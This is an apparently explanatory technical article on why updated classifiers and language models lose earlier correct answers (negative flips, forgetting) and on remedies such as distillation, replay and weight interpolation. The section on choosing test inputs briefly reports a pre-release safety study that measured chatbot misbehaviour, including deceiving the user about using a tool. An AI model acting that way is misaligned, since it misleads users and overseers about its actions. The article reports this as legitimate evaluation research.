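The second example doubles the chance of drawing a rare point but reduces the damage by only 2%, so the expected risk goes up. The risk keeps rising until there are 99 examples, when it is about 24% higher than with one. After that, the common points increasingly outweigh a single rare one, and the risk falls towards 0.000809.

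The proof shows that more data isn't guaranteed to reduce loss, but a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If this model only had to predict whether y is positive, it would be right on every input at every training size, so retraining would cause no flips.

In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) distinguish the effect above from two other ways more data can hurt, which do show up in error rates.

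| | Course of the learning curve | Condition | Recovery with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaking | Error climbs to a peak, often where the number of examples equals the number of features | The fit is unstable near that point | Yes |
| Dipping | Error is lowest at some finite size, then rises | The model cannot represent the best solution, and training minimises something other than the error rate | No |
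| Non-monotonic risk | Loss can rise at any size | Possible even when training minimises the same loss that the test uses | Yes, eventually, for squared loss |

Researchers also call peaking double descent, especially in neural networks. Dipping matters most for the loop in the previous section, because Loog and Viering report that active learning curves regularly dip. Uncertainty sampling can reach a lower error rate than training on every available label, so a team that later labels the rest of the pool and retrains may end up with a worse predictor. The dataset that Mussmann and Liang set aside also fits the description of dipping, because accuracy on it fell as random labels accumulated.

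It is unsettled how often this happens in practice. Loog and Viering cite a database of learning curves for 20 classifiers on 246 datasets, in which peaking was uncommon. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a newer version with more closely spaced training sizes, found more ill-behaved curves and called the earlier reassurance premature. Rescaling the input features can fix some of these curves. The control described above detects the problem in a particular update. If average accuracy is lower with the new labels than without them, the team should examine the labels and the model rather than look for a better seed. Some methods guard against the problem by keeping the old model unless the new one proves better.

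### New classes compete with old ones

The effect is much larger when the new labels introduce new classes. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Ricci and colleagues explain the resulting flips through the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. Suppose the old version gives a photograph of a cat 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "horse", a margin of 1.5. The new version adds a "dog" class and gives the photograph 4.2 for it, while the other two logits stay the same. The margin falls to −0.2, and the new version wrongly predicts "dog".

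Predicting a new class for an input from an old class is always wrong, so it can only replace a correct answer with a mistake or one mistake with another. Retraining also changes how the network represents the old classes. Ricci and colleagues point out that a network tends to spread its classes as far apart as possible, so adding classes leaves less room between neighbours. They also point out that the network may learn more general features, which separate the old classes less well.

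One experiment compared a network trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 with another trained on all 100. On test images from the original 50 classes, the error rate rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, and the negative flip rate (NFR) was 14.0%. On ImageNet, going from 500 to 1,000 classes raised the error rate on the old classes from 25.6% to 28.4%, with an NFR of 9.15%. Random variation between training runs can't fully explain these results, because changing only the seed leaves average accuracy unchanged.

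A batch of labels can shift the margins without adding a class. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a photograph a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog", odds of 1.5 to 1. The new batch doubles the number of dogs relative to cats in the training data. A classifier that learns these proportions will halve the odds to 0.75 to 1, so the probability of "cat" falls to 43% and the answer changes to "dog". Uncertainty sampling can cause such a shift, because it takes more examples from classes that the predictor separates poorly. If the mix of real inputs hasn't changed, the team can correct for the shift by weighting the training examples.

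### Penalising new errors

Ordinary training ignores which examples the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for mistakes on those examples. If the penalty has a weight of 1, those mistakes count double.

The researchers ran a game with paid workers to show why this might be worth doing. An AI assistant judged whether objects were defective, and workers could either accept its answer or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The true labels were random, so workers could not learn the task itself, only the kinds of object on which the assistant failed (blue squares, for example). After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

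The workers' scores improved when the update introduced no new errors, but when it did introduce them, the workers scored worse than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant. The payments help to explain the drop. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the assistant would earn 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The update was therefore worth at most 0.2 cents per round, and accepting one wrong recommendation cancelled the gain from 80 rounds. Bansal and colleagues chose the high penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, so the result may not hold when the penalty for a mistake is small.

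They also simulated updates on records of criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 200 training examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. With logistic regression and no penalty, the new version kept 72% of the old version's correct answers on reoffending, 66% on credit risk and 40% on hospital deaths, although it performed better overall on all three datasets. Adding the penalty raised these shares but reduced performance, slightly at low weights and more as the weight increased.

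The same idea works less well for large neural networks. Yan and colleagues tried it as a baseline when retraining on unchanged data. It lowered the NFR only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, and on iNaturalist it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07% and the error rate from 41.1% to 45.5%. They found it hard to set a weight high enough to matter without causing the network to memorise the training examples.

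### Copying the old version

The labels say only which class is correct. The old version's outputs contain more information, such as how close each of the other classes came. In distillation, the new version learns to reproduce these outputs as well as the labels. The obvious objection is that copying the old version also copies its mistakes, which the update was supposed to correct. Yan and colleagues' answer is focal distillation, which copies everything but puts more weight on the correct answers:

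loss = L(new, label) + [α + β × c] × D(new, old).

L is the usual classification loss, and D measures the distance between the two versions' outputs, for example half the sum of the squared differences between their logits. The value of c is 1 if the old version is right on the example and 0 if it is wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the old version's correct answers get a weight of 6 and its mistakes a weight of 1. On the mistakes, L trains the new version toward the correct label and away from the old version's answer.

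Why copy the mistakes at all? Yan and colleagues tested several weights with ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| α | β | What the new version copies | Error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 | Correct answers only | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 | Everything equally | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 5 | Everything, correct answers six times as strongly | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 20 | Everything, correct answers 21 times as strongly | 33.55% | 6.94% |

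Copying only the old network's correct answers was less effective than copying all of them. Yan and colleagues argue that the new network has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce that behaviour on new inputs. The best setting cut the NFR by 64% and raised the error rate by 0.18 points.

Xie and colleagues applied distillation only to training examples that the old version got right and the new version was currently getting wrong. For the update to the larger BERT, this lowered the average NFR on seven tasks from 4.57% to 2.91%, and average accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.3%. The distilled networks also trained for longer, which may account for part of the gain in accuracy. But when only the seed changed, the method raised the NFR on one large task from 3.56% to 4.32%.

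Cormier and colleagues change the labels instead, which works with almost any learning method that predicts a number. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, they replace each label with a target. If the old version was right, the target is halfway between its output and the true label. If it was wrong, the target is half the true label. Every target is on the correct side of zero, so the new version is never trained directly on a mistake. On three datasets with three learning methods each, this reduced churn by 14% to 46%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points.

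### Averaging out the chance

An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained networks, which averages out the random differences between training runs. It needs no information from the old version, so it can't copy that version's mistakes. When Yan and colleagues used 16 ResNet-18 networks for the old version and 16 others for the new one, the NFR fell from 6.44% to 1.70%, and the error rate fell to 26%. Adding more networks soon stopped improving the error rate but continued to lower the NFR. Each answer from a 16-network ensemble takes 16 times as much computation as one from a single network.

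Ensembles help less when the update changes more than the random seed. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five networks cut the average NFR by 56% when only the seed changed, but by 21% when the new version used the larger BERT. On small datasets, as the chemistry results show, the networks should train on different random samples. Prastalo and Jablonka trained two networks on different samples and added a penalty for disagreeing with each other. This lowered the disagreement between retrains on BACE from 16.1% to 5.7% and took about twice the compute of training a single network.

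Some methods avoid the computation needed to run many networks. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* trains networks side by side so that each learns from the others, then uses just one. This reduced the difference between retrains by 35% on a dataset of advertising clicks. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* keeps the old model and combines its output with the new one's, so it needs only two models.

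Averaging the weights instead of the outputs produces a single network. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, set each weight to α times its value in the old model plus (1 − α) times its value in the new one. They tested this on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, by increasing the training data from 1,000 to 1,500 labelled requests to a voice assistant. A fresh model trained on all 1,500 had 83.4% accuracy and an NFR of 3.3%. Interpolation reached the same accuracy with an NFR of 1.4%.

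The method doesn't work with a version trained from scratch, though. Two separately trained networks usually reach different minima of the training loss, and the weights between them perform badly. Schumann and colleagues therefore start the new version from the old weights and train it on all the data, old and new. That step alone lowered the NFR to 2.8%, and interpolation produced the rest of the reduction. The team can choose α without retraining, by trying several values on held-out data. Interpolation is less reliable when the update adds classes, because the old weights weren't trained on them. When the voice assistant gained 13 new types of request, the NFR fell from 3.2% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.2%. When a classifier of news articles gained a fourth topic, the NFR didn't improve.

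### Preserving the margins of old classes

Ricci and colleagues designed their method for new classes. During training, they add a constant to the logits of all the new classes. The network can then classify the new classes correctly with lower logits before the constant is added, but it has to learn higher logits for the old classes to keep them ahead. After training, they remove the constant, which leaves the old classes with larger margins. They also apply focal distillation from both the old version and an ordinary new version trained on all the classes. The ordinary new version supplies correct answers for the new classes and for old inputs that the old version got wrong, but it requires an extra training run.

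On CIFAR-100, this lowered the NFR from 14.04% to 9.26%, and on ImageNet from 9.15% to 6.09%. Overall accuracy rose slightly, by 0.6 and 0.1 points respectively, but it rose on the old classes and fell on the new ones. Half of the CIFAR-100 test images belong to the new classes, so their error rate can be calculated from the published figures. It rose from 37.8% to 42.8%, while the error rate on the old classes fell from 40.4% to 34.3%. On ImageNet, the error rate on the new classes rose by about 3.5 points. A team that added the classes because customers need them may not want to accept that loss.

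### How many old mistakes survive

The positive flip rate shows how many old mistakes each method preserves. The papers don't report it, but it equals the change in accuracy plus the NFR.

| Update | Training | Change in accuracy (points) | NFR | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many images per class (Yan and colleagues) | Ordinary | +4.93 | 3.98% | 8.91% |
| | Focal distillation | +3.68 | 2.85% | 6.53% |
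| | Ensembles of four | +4.30 | 2.75% | 7.05% |
| 1,000 to 1,500 labelled requests (Schumann and colleagues) | Ordinary | +1.6 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| | Interpolation | +1.6 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 50 to 100 classes, old classes only (Ricci and colleagues) | Ordinary | −7.13 | 14.04% | 6.91% |
| | Focal distillation | −6.17 | 11.94% | 5.77% |
| | Margin preservation | −1.05 | 9.26% | 8.21% |

The objection to copying is justified for focal distillation. With twice as many images, it avoided new errors on 1.13% of the inputs but gave up corrections on 2.38%, so it is worth using there only if a new error does more than about twice as much harm as an uncorrected old one. When the update also brought in a larger network, it gave up more than four corrections for each new error it avoided. The 64% reduction with almost no loss came from retraining on unchanged data, where there was little to gain from departing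 from the old version.

Interpolation preserved old mistakes and old correct answers in equal numbers, 1.9% of the inputs each, so it helps whenever a new error is worse than an old one. The ensembles also corrected fewer old mistakes, but they had fewer to correct because their old version was already about two points more accurate than a single network. Only margin preservation produced both more corrections and fewer new errors on the old classes, but it did worse on the new classes.

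## Continuing training from the old weights

Retraining from scratch repeats the work of training the old version. If a team has 100,000 old labels and buys 1,000 new ones, every pass over the enlarged data processes 101,000 examples, and the old version has already trained on nearly all of them. Fine-tuning takes less computation because the team starts from the old weights and continues training, in the simplest case on only the 1,000 new labels. For large language models this is often the only practical choice, because few organisations can repeat the original training or get hold of its data.

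Starting from the old weights avoids much of the random variation between separately trained networks. Schumann and colleagues lowered the NFR this way, but they kept the old examples in the training data. If a team leaves those examples out, the training loss no longer penalises mistakes on them, and the network can start to get them wrong, which researchers often call catastrophic forgetting.

### How correcting one answer breaks another

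Training changes the weights in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Because all inputs share the same weights, a step computed for one input also changes the scores of others.

A classifier with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies an input's two features by the weights, adds the results to get a score, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 or −1. The old weights are (0.5, 0).

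- Old input A has the features (2, 1) and the label +1. Its score is 1, so its loss is zero.
- New input B has the features (1, 2) and the label −1. Its score is 0.5, so the answer is wrong and the loss is 1.125.

The gradient for B is its error times its features, 1.5 × (1, 2) = (1.5, 3). With a step size of 0.2, the weights become (0.5 − 0.3, 0 − 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). B now has a score of −1 and a loss of zero. But A's score has dropped to −0.2 and its loss has risen to 0.72, so A is a negative flip.

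| Weights | Score of A (label +1) | Score of B (label −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old: (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5, wrong |
| After a step on B: (0.2, −0.6) | −0.2, wrong | −1.0 |
| After half that step: (0.35, −0.3) | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| After a full step on B, then one on A: (0.68, −0.36) | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Best for both: (1, −1) | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The damage to A follows a simple rule:

change in A's score = −step size × error on B × (A · B).

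A · B is the dot product of the features, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so A's score changes by −0.2 × 1.5 × 4 = −1.2. If the dot product were zero, the step would not change A's score. If B's label were +1 and its score too low, the same overlap would raise A's score. In a neural network, the rule holds approximately for small steps, with the gradient of each input's score in place of its features. The overlap that lets a network generalise from one example to similar ones can therefore also spread a correction to inputs where it is wrong.

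The last row of the table shows that two weights are enough to fit both inputs perfectly. The classifier forgets A because the step on B uses no information about A.

### Old tasks and old answers

Most continual learning studies train a network on a sequence of separate tasks, such as recognising digits and then recognising clothes, and measure how far average accuracy on the earlier tasks falls. The negative flips in the previous sections occur within one task, where average accuracy usually rises. New examples of the same task tend to resemble the old ones, so a training step on them helps the old ones more often than it hurts. Training on a different task is less likely to help the old examples, and the losses can be much larger.

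Both kinds of forgetting can arise from the same interference between gradients, and both produce negative flips, which average accuracy can hide even when the tasks differ. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a version trained further on code. The drop in average accuracy, the usual measure of forgetting, was small on general questions, but a question-by-question comparison showed that the new version had lost 7.6% of the answers and gained 6.2%.

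### What language models lose

Harmon and colleagues made nearly 30 such comparisons on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They sort the questions into the four outcomes from the first section, which they call retention (right both times), forgetting (a negative flip), backward transfer (a positive flip) and non-acquisition (wrong both times).

In a multiple-choice test, some flips are only lucky guesses that turn unlucky. To estimate how many, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. With four options, each lucky guess then comes with three wrong ones, so a model with 70% accuracy and 30% wrong answers must have guessed right on about 10% of the questions. They expect the new version to fail on these at its ordinary error rate, which gives

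chance flips = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy).

If the new version also has 70% accuracy, this comes to 10% × 30% = 3%, which they subtract from the NFR. They correct the positive flips in the same way.

The correction is probably too small, because questions that the old version guessed at are likely to be hard for the new version too. Suppose both versions can reliably answer the same 60% of the questions and guess at the rest. Both have 70% accuracy, and three quarters of the old version's lucky guesses turn into mistakes, so 7.5% of all answers are negative flips. The formula removes 3 percentage points and leaves 4.5 as apparent forgetting, although the new version has forgotten nothing. These tests also sampled the models' words partly at random, which can change an answer without any training. The lower figures in the following table may therefore include little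 real forgetting.

| Type of further training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Large collections of code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning (learning to follow requests) | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning, starting from a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning, starting from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

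Gains and losses often nearly cancel. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion weights, lost 10.8% of the answers and gained 11.4%. The results varied widely by subject. In mathematics the model gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%, while on questions about sports and films it gained 3.9% and lost 25.3%. Larger models usually lost fewer answers. Across instruction-tuned versions of Qwen's code model, the loss fell from 13.0% with three billion weights to 8.4% with 32 billion.

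The worst result, 28.8%, came from a model trained on a large set of mathematics problems. Some losses in narrowly trained models were formatting errors. Certain code models put their answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test required an option's letter. A clearer prompt may recover such answers, so these errors don't prove that the knowledge is gone, but they are still regressions for anyone whose software requires a letter.

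Forgetting can also affect the task that the new examples teach. In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 39,000 problems they built from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 78.0% on GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, with an NFR of 2.5%. But it fell from 46.2% to 39.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems, with an NFR of 9.1%. The model lost about one in five of its earlier correct answers on MATH, and only 2.6% of the problems were positive flips.

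The NFR can never be smaller than the drop in accuracy, whatever the cause. Xu and colleagues take an NFR above the 6.5-point drop as support for forgetting, but the way the answers changed is better evidence. In one problem, f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) and f(2) = 9, and the task is to find f(5). The old version treated f as an exponential function, found f(x) = 3ˣ and answered 243. The new version worked step by step from known values, wrongly used f(4)/f(2) as f(3), and answered 81. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on short, direct solutions made the model less likely to use its background knowledge.

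### Images that lapse and recover

Some forgetting happens even when every example stays in the training data. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the transformer DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and on photographs of birds. After each epoch (one pass over the data), they checked which training images each network classified correctly.

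Depending on the network and dataset, 55% to 77% of the images stayed correct once the network got them right. Most of the others turned wrong and later recovered. Among images that turned wrong at least once, a correct answer had a 2% to 5% chance of turning wrong in the next epoch, while a wrong answer had a 47% to 70% chance of turning right again. Fewer than 1% of all images turned wrong and stayed wrong.

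At those rates, the network misclassifies an image of this kind in roughly 3% to 10% of the epochs after it first learns the image. The images the new version gets wrong therefore depend partly on when training stops. These rates are for training images and may differ for new inputs.

The same images tended to be forgotten in repeated runs of the same network. Daga and Ramu ranked the images by how readily they were forgotten, and the rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.59. The correlation between the two different networks was only 0.19 to 0.30, so a list of easily forgotten inputs from one network is a poor guide to which inputs another will forget.

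### Does a change in outputs predict forgetting?

A team that fine-tunes a language model can't test everything the old version could do. It would help to have a warning sign that needs only the new task's inputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' outputs. For one input, it is

Σ old(y) × log(old(y) / new(y)),

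where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities that the two versions give to each. It is zero if the versions behave identically, and large if the new version rarely gives answers that the old one often gave.

Shenfeld and colleagues arrived at this measure by comparing two ways of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. When both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved scores on older benchmarks much better. They found the same result with a robot-control model.

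To find out why, they used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even and to recognise clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever fine-tuning method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

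In the digit task, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally right. For a more direct test, the researchers calculated the set that required the smallest divergence from the old version. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the answers in the training data matter more than the algorithm.

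Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but a weaker link to divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, they measured the average drop in accuracy on the other two, on MATH and on two safety tests. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers from a larger model and on correct answers that the model itself had generated before training. These are their results for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, with the KL divergence first and the drop in percentage points after it:

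| New task | Own initial answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across these nine runs and nine more with a small Llama model, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the run with the larger divergence had less forgetting.

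The gap between 71% and 27% overstates the disagreement between the two papers. Chen and colleagues calculated one correlation across all three tasks, although divergences on Countdown are far larger than on the others, and they estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Their figures still rule out a single divergence limit that is safe for every task. A divergence of 34.9 went with almost no forgetting on Countdown, while a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU went with a 14-point drop. Divergence is reasonable for spotting a drastic difference between training methods on the same new task, but a team choosing between two similar supervised runs should test both on old inputs.

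### Training on the model's own answers

Both groups attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model generates during training. Training on such data might change the model less. Suppose the old version answers a question with "1/2" 40% of the time, with "0.5" 20% of the time and wrongly otherwise. Rewarding every correct answer can raise the first two to 67% and 33%, which keeps their proportions. Supervised training with "0.5" as the only label pushes the model to abandon "1/2", a larger change that makes it no more accurate.

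Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof measures closeness by the KL divergence with the old and new models swapped. In the digit experiment, this swapped version predicted forgetting almost as well as the original (93%).

The measured benefit is large. These are Chen and colleagues' results for the eight-billion-weight Llama model, in percentage points:

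| New task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on new task | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They also tested other explanations. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the old outputs, but removing it had little effect except for Llama models on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether learning from wrong answers explained the difference. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used wrong answers from an outside source caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

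Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting after both kinds of training. They compared published models, which differ in their data, starting points and amount of training, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of the method itself. It does show that a team can't assume a model is safe from forgetting just because its developer used reinforcement learning. And the drops in the table above are averages, which can hide negative flips.

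On-policy training takes more compute because the model must keep generating answers. Chen and colleagues generated five answers per prompt, or 100,000 over two epochs of 10,000 Countdown prompts. The method also needs a way to score the answers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for an essay. A variant that takes less compute generates new answers only at the start of each epoch and uses the correct ones for supervised training. It matched the new-task accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting. Generating all the answers once, before training, was not enough, as the "own initial answers" column above shows.

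### Replaying old examples

Replay puts some old examples back into the training data. In the two-weight example, one step on A after the step on B restores A's score to 1 and leaves B just on the correct side of zero. Each repetition of the two steps moves the weights closer to (1, −1), which fits both inputs.

For the team with 100,000 old labels, replaying one old example for every new one doubles the compute needed for fine-tuning, from 1,000 to 2,000 examples per epoch. That is still about a fiftieth of the compute for an epoch on all the data. The team has to store the old data and have permission to reuse them. If the original data are unavailable, the old version of the model can generate substitutes, which Harmon and colleagues list among the remedies for language models.

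Replay can also help reinforcement learning, where a model may stop solving problems that it solved earlier in the same training run, even with on-policy data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tests a method that stores the model's past correct answers and adds a supervised step on them to the ordinary training. The method favours problems that the model seldom solves, since easy ones would otherwise fill the store. Replay reduced the paper's measure of lasting losses in seven of eight settings. In all eight, it raised the share of problems on which the model improved without setbacks.

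Choosing the examples at random wastes effort on those in no danger. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, treat the choice as a prediction problem:

1. Collect the new examples that a language model gets wrong.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each one for a few steps.
3. Run each copy on old examples and record which answers it has lost.
4. Train a second model on these records. Given one corrected example and one old example, it predicts whether learning the first will make the language model forget the second.

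In terms of the gradient calculation, the forecaster learns which pairs of examples interfere, so that later updates can skip the third step. Without the forecaster, checking 100 separate corrections against 100,000 old examples would take ten million runs of the language model.

Predicting which examples a network will forget does not necessarily lead to a better predictor. Daga and Ramu used images' losses after five epochs of one run to partly predict which images a network would forget in another (a correlation of 0.29 to 0.43). They then showed the network the vulnerable images up to 28 times as often as the safest ones, but none of their 48 comparisons found a significant difference in accuracy from uniform sampling. With three runs per method, they could have detected only differences of about four points or more, and they did not count negative flips on test images. All the images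 also stayed in the training data throughout, whereas replay brings back examples that would otherwise be missing. A team that uses forecasts to choose replay examples should compare the results with random replay of the same size.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Other remedies keep the new weights close to the old ones, most simply by taking a smaller step. In the two-weight example, taking half a step on B leaves both answers correct, though B's score is only −0.25. In Chen and colleagues' supervised runs, using a tenth of the usual step size reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten epochs instead of two.

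The distance the weights move is a crude measure of harm. The step that broke A moved them by 0.67, while the move from the old weights to (1, −1) covers 1.12 and breaks nothing. Direction matters more, and the longer move is in a direction that leaves A's score unchanged. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method, is designed to account for this by penalising changes most heavily in the weights that matter most to the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a distance weighted this way explained 58% of the variation in forgetting in their digit experiment, compared with 34% for a plain sum of the changes. KL divergence explained far more, which is a reason to limit changes in the outputs instead, as distillation does. Distillation requires running the old version during training, and the choice of inputs on which to compare the two versions still matters.

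Averaging the old and new weights after training takes almost no compute, and it more than halved the NFR in Schumann and colleagues' test with 500 additional labels. It worked less well after heavier training, when Harmon and colleagues merged three language models with the versions they came from. One merged model improved slightly, one got worse, and one often repeated words without reaching an answer. The researchers suspect the weights had moved too far apart. A team should therefore test any merged model on old and new inputs before relying on it.

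## Comparing the two versions case by case

None of the training methods above removes every negative flip, so a team has to look for the remaining ones before release. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect test inputs that neither version trained on.
2. Run both versions on all of them and save the answers.
3. Label the inputs and sort them into the four outcomes.
4. Count the flips, overall and in each slice (a subset defined in advance, such as one language or customer group), and read through the negative ones.

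The first step excludes the newest labels if the new version was trained on them, because testing on them would make the new version look better than it is.

### Which inputs to test

Most test inputs should be a random sample of real traffic, meaning the inputs that users actually send. As explained earlier, labels from uncertainty sampling would give biased flip rates. To see how large the bias can be, suppose the old version had low confidence on 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs in the running example, and the flips divide as follows:

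| | Low confidence | High confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Old version right | 1,300 | 7,700 | 9,000 |
| Positive flips | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Negative flips | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +15 | −1.25 | +2 |

A test set of only low-confidence inputs would show a gain of 15 points and miss 180 of the 300 new errors. The high-confidence inputs have few old mistakes to correct, but they contain 86% of the correct answers that an update can turn into errors.

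A team can still test low-confidence inputs more heavily, as long as every input has some chance of selection. If it labels half of the low-confidence inputs and one in 20 of the others, it should find about 60 and 9 negative flips. Multiplying the 60 by 2 and the 9 by 20 gives 120 + 180 = 300, the right total. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives weights of this kind for inputs chosen one after another, and *Active Testing* (2021) applies them to test sets. However, the estimate for the high-confidence inputs will typically be off by 60 or so, because it rests on only about nine flips. Weighted selection is therefore a poor way to save labels if the main worry is negative flips among high-confidence inputs.

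OpenAI has compared random and selected test inputs on its own chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform sample of real conversations with one GPT-5 model, removed a reply from each and had the next model write a new one. Automated graders then measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. For misbehaviours whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave predicted it in 7 of 13, hardly better than chance.

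The size of the predicted change was less reliable. For one misbehaviour, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one, including in the software tools the model can call.

Even a perfect random sample seldom contains rare cases. A kind of request that makes up one in 50,000 inputs has an 18% chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. Teams therefore also keep a regression test set, a fixed collection of cases that every new version must pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling it with core tasks and previously observed failures. The team reruns the set whenever the model, the prompt template, the search ranking or the underlying documents change. Each case specifies a requirement, such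 as "does not reveal the patient's name", so a new version can word its answer differently and still pass.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) groups such cases by the kind of damage a failure would do. For an assistant that writes code, one group might test database functions, another might test security, and a third might check whether the output is valid JSON, a data format that other programs read. Each group has its own requirement, so a better score on database code can't make up for broken JSON.

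Researchers ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and login code was mostly stable, but structured output often changed. One model wrapped the requested data in extra fields, and another wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model's name had not changed. Random variation could explain that failure just as well as a silent update could.

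The trial is too small to estimate how often updates break such requirements. Chishti and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand to test for failures they expected, and they describe the coverage of such test sets as an open problem. A pass rate on hand-picked cases also doesn't estimate the NFR, and it becomes less informative each time the developers adjust the predictor to pass the same cases.

### Testing the net gain

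Once the team has counted the flips, it needs to know whether the difference between them could be luck. McNemar's test answers this using only the inputs on which one version is right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of these inputs would be as likely to be a positive flip as a negative one, like a fair coin. The test statistic is

(positive flips − negative flips)² / (positive flips + negative flips).

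With a fair coin, the statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In the running example, it is (500 − 300)² / 800 = 50, so the gain in accuracy is almost certainly real.

But a significant result shows only that the update corrects more errors than it introduces. The test doesn't measure how much harm the 300 new errors do. For the alternative in the first section, with 1,000 positive and 800 negative flips, the statistic is 200² / 1,800 = 22, which is also far above 3.84, even though that update introduces errors on 8% of all inputs.

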